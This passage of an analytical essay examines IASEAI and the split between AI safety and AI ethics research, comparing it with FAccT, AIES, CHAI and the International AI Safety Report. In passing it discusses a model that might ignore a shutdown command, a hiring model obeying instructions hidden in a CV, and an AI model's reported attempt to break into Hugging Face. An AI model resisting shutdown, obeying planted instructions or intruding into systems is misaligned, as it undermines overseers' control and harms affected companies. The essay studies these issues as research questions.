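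A safety researcher would see a system pursuing the wrong objective, while an ethics researcher would see a majority losing its say. To fix the problem, both would have to decide how much each person's preference should count and then turn that decision into a training method. This fits critical bridging of problems, even if the speakers never mentioned the quarrel between safety and ethics. Knott saw it as a weakness that the people discussing how to consult the public were mostly American academics.

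Participants disagreed more openly about fairness. According to Forrester, some thought bias could never be removed and that people would have to live with it. Derek Leben of Carnegie Mellon suggested ranking and combining several fairness metrics, using the philosophy of John Rawls, who judged institutions largely by how they treat the worst off. Participants disagreed about how to measure bias but widely agreed on involving the people affected. This was mostly an argument within AI ethics, about the conflict between metrics that also arises in the hiring model.

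### What attendees thought, and the call to action

Attendees disagreed about which side the conference favoured. *IASEAI '25* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for AI safety laws, says the event "primarily convened those already committed to AI safety". By contrast, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, praised the work shown by IASEAI and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that tests AI for social harms, as grounded in real problems and seriously engaged with present-day harm. Her comments appear in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025).

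The Center for AI Policy and Pfefferkorn can both be right, because the Center wanted opponents of regulation to attend, while Pfefferkorn was comparing the talks with earlier discussions of hypothetical risks. The posters support her view, since they included work on how generative AI affects marginalised groups and on whose cultural values language models express. Forrester complained that the ordinary businesses that buy AI, and could demand safer products, were also missing.

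At a separate AI conference in Paris around the same time, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called AI regulation "medieval", according to Knott. The differences between Crawford and Tegmark look modest by comparison, since both want governments to restrain AI companies. An outside opponent helps hold a coalition together, but it also gives members a reason not to discuss their disagreements.

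On the last day, IASEAI issued a ten-point call to action for lawmakers, academics and the public. Published summaries describe five of the points. The Schwartz Reisman Institute mentions the first three below, and Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, a copy of an older Wikipedia article, adds the other two.

| Point | Whose concern it serves |
|---|---|
| Recognise the significance of new developments in AI | Mainly safety, which worries about rapidly growing abilities |
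| Prevent AI from disrupting institutions and society | Mainly ethics, and close to the talks by Ressa and Stiglitz |
| Spend more public money on research | Both |
| Cooperate globally | Both, though Tegmark wanted it chiefly to stop a race to AGI |
| Adopt binding safety standards | Safety in its wording, but ethics groups also want enforceable rules |

These points are broad enough for either community to endorse without conceding anything, and they don't rank harms by priority. A statement can count as joint institutional work, one of the marks of critical bridging, if both sides draft it and resolve real differences in doing so. The Schwartz Reisman Institute says only that IASEAI derived the statement from the research and discussions at the conference. Without knowing who argued for what, it is safer to describe the statement as coexistence than as critical bridging.

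### Kate Crawford

Crawford had made the distraction argument herself in 2024, in her opening keynote at CHI, the main conference on how people use computers. In her abstract, published in CHI 2024's *Keynotes*, she says that those who warn most loudly about existential risk are also building the technology, and that the alarm brings them investment and political power. Meanwhile, she writes, "a slowly-unfolding reality is being obscured", by which she means the lasting harm that existing AI does to the environment, the economy and elections.

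Nine months later she spoke at a conference that opened with a warning about the future of humanity, and her talk is well documented. She probably also sat on the steering committee that set up IASEAI, but the source for this is a copied encyclopedia article on Surf Wiki, which is weak evidence.

She spoke about the environment, arguing that cheaper language models might consume more energy overall because of the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient can increase its total use. She wanted regulators to make companies account for their energy sources, emissions and the whole life of their products, and suggested that the EU's AI Act could treat climate damage as a risk to assess. These arguments do not contradict the CHI abstract, and the accounts by Knott and SCTY do not mention her repeating the abstract's attack.

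The abstract was aimed at people who sound the alarm while building the technology. Russell and Tegmark are academics who want to restrain the companies, so joining them was not a conversion and did not require her to retract anything. IASEAI did link communities by recruiting a serious critic and giving her a prominent platform, but her talk itself fits compartmentalized coexistence. It would have been critical bridging only if someone had asked her in public whether Dragan, who works on safety at a company building AGI, was part of the problem she had described.

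### The 2026 conference

The second conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House in Paris. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. No independent count confirms the figure, and the article seems favourable to the event, which it calls "the most honest three days in AI this year". Auditors and campaigners also took part, so "researchers" is a loose description.

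Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*, a participant's account, describes a panel on AI, human values and social norms. Nathan Walker presented an index of AI and human rights, and April Yoder presented one on AI and democratic values. Marc Rotenberg, the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, spoke on trends in governance. The panel also included Zuzanna Wojciak of WITNESS, a human rights group. Everyone named approached AI through rights or governance, so this looks like another case of the two fields coexisting, with an ethics session held at a shared venue.

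IASEAI's 2026 conference also included workshops. Werner (2026), in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI'26*, announced a full-day workshop on governance called "Who Watches the Watchers?", with a speaker from BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. DFKI, a German research centre, organised another with CERTAIN, a European research centre, to strengthen collaboration between disciplines, according to DFKI's *IASEAI2026 conference interdisciplinary collaboration for safe and trustworthy AI*. The second workshop's purpose is closer to critical bridging, though collaboration between disciplines could mean computer scientists working with lawyers who already agree with them.

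Jožef Stefan Institute's *Global Experts Gather in Paris for International Conference* reports calls for international "red lines" to keep AI consistent with human rights and safety. Drawing up these red lines could be a good joint project for the safety and ethics communities if they had to agree on a list. A safety researcher might start with AI that copies itself and an ethics researcher with police use of face recognition, and each would have to decide whether the other's item belonged on the list.

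### Who governs and who pays

A small board holds formal power in IASEAI. Surf Wiki lists its members as Russell, the interim executive director Mark Nitzberg, and Amir Banifatemi, none of them a prominent critic of AI safety. The fourteen-member steering committee it lists is broader. Crawford, the sociologist Alondra Nelson and IBM's Francesca Rossi are known largely for work on AI's social effects or ethics, while Bengio and Tegmark are leading voices on catastrophic risk. Others come from law, policy and industry.

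Ethics researchers have a clearer place on the Council, which develops IASEAI's policies and guides its strategy on community, research, policy and education. According to the CDAC Network, the Council's Community Committee includes Mitchell and Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, Rossi, and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies how data and AI affect society. Tara Steele of the Safe AI for Children Alliance and CDAC's director, Helen McElhinney, are also members. McElhinney chairs a working group on people's right to know when AI is shaping decisions about them.

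Luccioni's membership is striking because she now helps guide an association led by people who hold some of the views she criticised in her 2023 TED talk, "AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think". Roytburg and Miller cite the talk as a sign of how open the split had become. Her role is joint institutional work in form, but its practical significance depends on whether the board follows the Council's advice and whether ethics researchers are as well represented in research and policy as they are in community. If ethics researchers mainly looked after membership while safety researchers set the research agenda, the Council would reproduce the division of labour that marks coexistence.

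IASEAI has grown to more than 2,000 members, but much of its known funding comes from two grants from one safety organisation, the Future of Life Institute. The institute published a grant of $1.85 million on 1 February 2025, five days before the first conference, and another of $1.95 million on 17 July 2026. The institute's president, Tegmark, spoke at the conference and is listed on the steering committee.

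The institute has a strong view and a place in IASEAI, which give it the means to influence the organisation. IASEAI's staff might also avoid displeasing the source of $3.8 million without being told to. But the grants do not show that this happened. Both are for general support, so IASEAI decides how to spend them, and nobody can say how dependent it is on them without seeing its full budget. The 2025 programme also gave time to Crawford and Stiglitz, whose main concerns are far from the institute's. A dispute in which IASEAI took a position that the institute opposed, or dropped one after the institute objected, would be better evidence of whether the funding affects its positions.

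The grants are also some evidence against the distraction argument, because money from people worried about extinction probably helped pay for talks on present harms such as energy use, inequality and disinformation. A critic could fairly answer that the institute could instead have given the $3.8 million to an ethics organisation, which would have spent all of it on those harms.

### The papers

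IASEAI's papers show what researchers bring to it, beyond the people it can attract as speakers and committee members. According to its instructions to contributors, AAAI Press, the publishing arm of a large AI research society, handles the proceedings of the second conference. The papers are peer reviewed, which gives safety researchers a kind of venue they had lacked.

The 2026 Proceedings of IASEAI Conference contain 58 items. The 25 classified here are those with first authors from Li to Scher in alphabetical order, which has no obvious connection with subject. A paper counts as safety or ethics if its title is mainly about that field's concerns, and privacy counts as an ethics concern. A paper counts as both if its title combines the two fields, and as neither otherwise.

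- **Safety, 9 papers.** Examples are *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.
- **Ethics, 7 papers.** They include *AI Greenwashing?*, on companies' environmental policies, and *Detecting and Reasoning About Bias in Multimodal Content*.
- **Both, 4 papers.** One tests how safely chatbots respond to users showing signs of psychosis, and another is *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*.
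- **Neither, 5 papers.** Among these are *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, on data centres outside the United States, and a model that predicts foot complications in diabetic patients.

Classifying papers by title is imprecise, and another reader might classify three or four differently. The two fields are still fairly evenly represented, more so than among the main speakers of 2025. Most papers belong to only one field, so the collection fits coexistence, although a paper on reinforcement learning wouldn't be expected to discuss greenwashing.

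Of the 20 papers that belong to at least one field, four (20 percent) cover both, compared with 9.5 percent in the twelve conferences that Roytburg and Miller studied. The higher share is mildly encouraging, but even if IASEAI's true share were 9.5 percent, a random sample of 20 would contain at least four such papers about one time in nine. The two counts also used different rules, and one of the four papers is Roytburg and Miller's own study of the divide.

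The psychosis paper addresses a problem shared by AI safety and AI ethics. The system fails in a way its makers did not intend, which is a safety question, and people may already be suffering from that failure, which is an ethics question. Clinicians have to specify which answers are harmful before engineers can test for them at scale.

Roytburg and Miller praise IASEAI as "an inaugural act of unification" but complain that calls for papers, including IASEAI's, still tend to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. The 2025 tracks that ICT4Peace names support this complaint. They were global coordination, safety engineering, manipulation, alignment, interpretability and controlling real systems. Most of these are familiar safety topics, and none is an obvious fit for research on discrimination in hiring.

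Roytburg and Miller want joint tracks, workshops and doctoral programmes that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. They also propose shared tests, such as one that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get round its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. Such a test would expose any conflict between the two goals, and its designers would have to decide how to handle it. Mixed review may be the hardest of these changes, because a paper would have to satisfy two sets of experts who disagree about what counts as good evidence. IASEAI accepted Roytburg and Miller's paper for its own proceedings, so its reviewers were at least willing to publish people who think IASEAI has not gone far enough.

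## How IASEAI compares with FAccT, AIES, CHAI and the International AI Safety Report

Four older projects do parts of the job that IASEAI has taken on. FAccT and AIES are the two ethics conferences. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is Russell's research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The International AI Safety Report is a government-commissioned review of the science.

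| | Founded | Who decides what gets in | Harms covered | Whom it brings together | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IASEAI | 2024, by a steering committee under Russell | Organisers choose speakers; reviewers choose papers | Present and catastrophic | Researchers, officials, campaigners | Conference, proceedings, policy positions |
| FAccT | 2018, by researchers who had run workshops on fairness | Reviewers and area chairs from several disciplines | Social harms of computing, but not "purely hypothetical" ones | Computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists | Conference and papers |
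| AIES | 2018, by the societies AAAI and ACM | Reviewers, under chairs from four fields | Mostly social harms, with room for control and alignment | Computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers, social scientists | Conference and papers |
| CHAI | 2016, by Russell and colleagues | Its own faculty | Machines that pursue the wrong objective | Mostly technical researchers | Research, trained researchers, annual workshop |
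| International AI Safety Report | 2023, by governments at Bletchley | Yoshua Bengio and the writers, with advice from a panel that governments nominate | Risks from general-purpose AI | Scientists and governments | A report and updates |

### FAccT

FAccT held its first conference, then named FAT*, at New York University in February 2018. According to a press release from FAccT (2018), the conference had 17 peer-reviewed papers and grew out of a workshop on fairness in machine learning that had run for over four years. For 2026, FAccT (2026) reported that it accepted 325 of 985 submissions, or 33 percent.

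FAccT's strategic plan (2019) promised a "big tent" but required research problems to be "realistic over the near-term". It excluded "purely hypothetical" problems and work that did not engage deeply with the social side of a problem. Both exclusions remain in the call for papers for FAccT 2027.

The distraction argument rests partly on the premise that catastrophic risk is speculative, and this rule bars speculative work. But the rule predates the dispute over the pause letter, and it would also exclude a fanciful fairness problem. How much safety work it excludes depends on what reviewers consider hypothetical. They could accept a test of whether the hiring model obeys instructions hidden in a CV, provided the paper dealt with the effects on applicants. They would probably reject a proof about how a superhuman machine would respond to a shutdown command. A paper on an AI model breaking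 into another company would have seemed hypothetical in 2019, but it no longer does since the attempt on Hugging Face.

In its call for 2025, FAccT invited "technical approaches to AI safety". A year later it changed this to "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety", which means studying a system together with the people and institutions around it. With the new wording, FAccT welcomes safety researchers on condition that they work more like ethics researchers. Andrew Smart and colleagues had argued for this approach in a tutorial at the 2024 conference. According to MINT Lab's *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?*, the tutorial presented safety as a social, organisational and political challenge and aimed to widen the subject beyond alignment and existential risk.

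The main talks lean further towards ethics than the calls do. The 2026 keynote speakers at FAccT were Charlton McIlwain, who studies race and computing; Lucy Suchman, who spoke about data-driven warfare; and Jutta Treviranus, who spoke about people whose lives are too unusual for AI to predict. The panels covered climate change and Canadian AI policy. In 2025, the Princeton psychologist Molly Crockett did discuss superintelligence on the main stage, but she criticised the idea. She argued that utopian visions of superintelligent machines depend on pessimism about people, and that standard tests favour the things machines do well.

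### AIES

AIES is IASEAI's closest predecessor. In its first announcement, AIES included "value alignment, data handling and bias" among the concerns behind the new conference. Its first call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, listed "human-level AI" and "controlling AI" alongside fairness and transparency.

The first AIES conference, held in New Orleans in February 2018, covered both AI safety and AI ethics, as its organisers had intended. According to AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018), it opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence. The next morning, an hour on value alignment was immediately followed by an hour on bias and fairness, in the same room and with the same chair. Russell sat on the programme committee, and Francesca Rossi, whom Surf Wiki lists on IASEAI's steering committee, was one of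 the programme chairs. The sponsors included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute, which made its first grant to IASEAI seven years later.

A shared venue existed six years before IASEAI, but it doesn't seem to have produced much shared work. Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei, who both had papers there, described the event in AI Matters (2018), the newsletter of ACM's AI group. They recalled vigorous discussion, but also papers "often with little connection to each other".

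Within a few years researchers were counting AIES as an ethics venue. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues surveyed AI ethics by reading four years of papers from FAccT and AIES. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also classify every paper in AIES's proceedings as ethics, which would include Ryan Carey's 2018 paper on when a machine might ignore a shutdown command. Roytburg and Miller are more cautious, and label both conferences "Ethics and Safety-Specific".

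The simplest explanation for the label is the conference's name, which mentions ethics but not safety. Submissions more than tripled, from 237 in 2023 to 748 in 2025, according to AIES's *Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, & Society* (2025), but Birhane and colleagues had applied the label before that, so growth is a weaker explanation. Safety researchers' habit of publishing elsewhere probably mattered as well.

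AIES has never excluded safety research. Its 2026 call for papers, reproduced by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc in *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, lists "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems" among about 30 topics. This invites more technical work than FAccT's call does, but the AIES organisers especially encouraged papers grounded in real deployments and institutions.

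Recent AIES programmes show that the audience leans towards ethics. Smith (2026), in *What’s on the programme at #AIES2026?*, lists four keynotes, on threats to human rights, AI governance in the Nordic public sector, the limits of responsible AI, and what computer security can teach AI and AI ethics. Only the security talk is close to AI safety. The use of the word "alignment" has also changed. In 2018 the session on value alignment included Carey's paper on shutdown, while a 2025 session was titled "Alignment with Whom?", which is the question ethics researchers ask.

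Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher who led the drafting of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, addressed the divide directly in a 2025 AIES keynote. She conceded much of the scoping argument, writing in the abstract on AIES's *Keynote Speakers* page that early ethics documents offered abstract principles with little or no information on how to act on them. But she also worried about the technical turn that followed, because it led people to talk about safety instead of ethics and risk instead of harm. A safety researcher could have given a useful reply, and IASEAI would be a natural place for that debate.

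### CHAI

Russell founded CHAI in 2016 to steer AI research towards systems that are provably beneficial to people. The centre's best-known idea is that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from them. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel used this idea to explain why a machine might let people switch it off.

Suppose the hiring model is about to send a batch of rejection letters. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company would value this at +10, and a 40 percent chance that the company would value it at −10. The model has three options:

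- **Send the letters at once.** The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Switch itself off.** The value is 0.
- **Ask a manager, who stops the letters if they are a mistake.** The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The model does best by leaving the manager in charge. In general, if *U* is the unknown value of an action, the expected value of asking is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is at least as large as both E[*U*] and 0. The result assumes that the manager knows what the company wants and that asking has no downside.

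Carey's paper at the first AIES challenged another assumption, that the programmers have described the possible goals correctly. If an error makes the model certain that the letters are worth +10, it calculates that asking the manager is also worth +10, so it gains nothing by waiting.

An ethics researcher would object instead that the numbers measure what the company wants, so they leave out the rejected applicants' interests unless somebody decides to include them. CHAI's theory therefore leads to the question of whose interests should count, which ethics researchers have studied for years. The social choice session at IASEAI's first conference took up a version of it. CHAI also runs an annual workshop, but ethics researchers are less likely to press the point there because it draws mostly technical researchers, largely by invitation.

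Russell leads both CHAI and IASEAI, and Mark Nitzberg is CHAI's executive director and IASEAI's interim executive director, so two of the three board members listed by Surf Wiki come from a single safety centre. Dragan, who spoke at IASEAI's 2025 conference, is a Berkeley professor with long ties to CHAI.

Safety researchers have good reason to see IASEAI as their own, because they already know and trust the people who run it. Ethics researchers could reasonably suspect that they are guests in an organisation that a safety centre set up. Nothing shows that CHAI dictates IASEAI's positions, and any new association has to recruit its first staff from somewhere. But because its staff overlap with CHAI's, IASEAI has a responsibility to give ethics researchers real authority.

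Russell and Nitzberg are also harder to classify than their centre, CHAI. They wrote a paper with Brian Judge on how to regulate AI, which Roytburg and Miller cite as an example of AI ethics research on accountability. Ethics researchers might find more to agree with in that paper than at a CHAI workshop.

### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report as a shared account of the evidence on AI risks. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel, but Bengio and the writers had the final say on the content. The report summarises research and does not recommend policies. A second edition followed in February 2026, without the support of the United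 States.

Roytburg and Miller complain that such reports concentrate on technical control and existential risk while "largely neglecting" bias and fairness. They cite the 2025 edition, which is a poor example. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and bias has its own section under malfunctions, next to loss of control. The two editions compare as follows:

| Subject | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
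|---|---|---|
| Bias | Own section | No section of its own |
| Privacy | Own section | No section of its own |
| Work | Own section | Own section |
| Loss of control, the main route to existential risk | Own section | Own section |

The 2025 International AI Safety Report has a section on bias that covers discrimination by race, gender, age and disability, among other things, and says that reducing bias can conflict with accuracy or privacy. The report also concludes that the AI systems of the time could not cause loss of control, and notes that experts disagreed widely about whether later systems would.

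The complaint fits the 2026 edition much better. That edition narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's abilities. It dropped the separate sections on bias, privacy, the environment and copyright, and added one on human autonomy. An official who read only this edition would learn less about the harms that ethics researchers document, which is what Roytburg and Miller feared. A government might defend the narrower scope by pointing out that other bodies already study bias.

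The 2025 edition had a more mixed group of contributors than the word "safety" in its title suggests. Roytburg and Miller's bibliography lists Deborah Raji, Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, all known for work on AI's social effects, alongside Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Emma Strubell, who spoke on FAccT's 2026 climate panel. They all put their names to one document that covered both sets of harms and recorded where experts disagreed. That comes closer to joint institutional work than IASEAI's ten-point call to action, whose published summaries record no disagreements.

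### What IASEAI adds and what the others do better

IASEAI is the only one of the five that recruits members from both communities and campaigns on their behalf. AAAI and ACM have members, but people join them mainly as computer scientists. FAccT and AIES publish research that campaigners can use, but don't lobby for particular laws, and the International AI Safety Report leaves the choice of policy to governments. If both safety and ethics researchers want a binding rule, IASEAI can tell a legislature so more easily than the others can.

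IASEAI also has the most evenly mixed programme. The sample of its 2026 papers contained nearly as many on ethics as on safety. The recent keynotes at FAccT and AIES were far less balanced, and CHAI's workshop is mostly technical.

The ethics conferences publish more research. FAccT accepted 325 papers in 2026 and AIES accepted 238 in 2025, each several times the number in IASEAI's 2026 proceedings. FAccT is also open about how it is run. Its programme chairs published the number of papers at each stage of review and admitted that some reviews lacked detail. The bylaws of FAccT (2023) limit steering committee members to two consecutive two-year terms, and FAccT publishes statements about their employers and funding. IASEAI could easily copy these practices, which would help answer doubts about its ties to CHAI and the Future of Life Institute.

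CHAI is better placed to develop a theory over many years, and the International AI Safety Report reaches governments directly. IASEAI can draw on both through the people it shares with them.

The history of AIES suggests, though, that IASEAI could lose its balance between safety and ethics. AIES began with a similar mix of subjects, some of the same people and one of the same funders, but within about four years researchers were treating it as an ethics conference. IASEAI's board and known funding both lean towards safety, so if it lost that balance, it would more likely become a safety conference with a few sessions on ethics.
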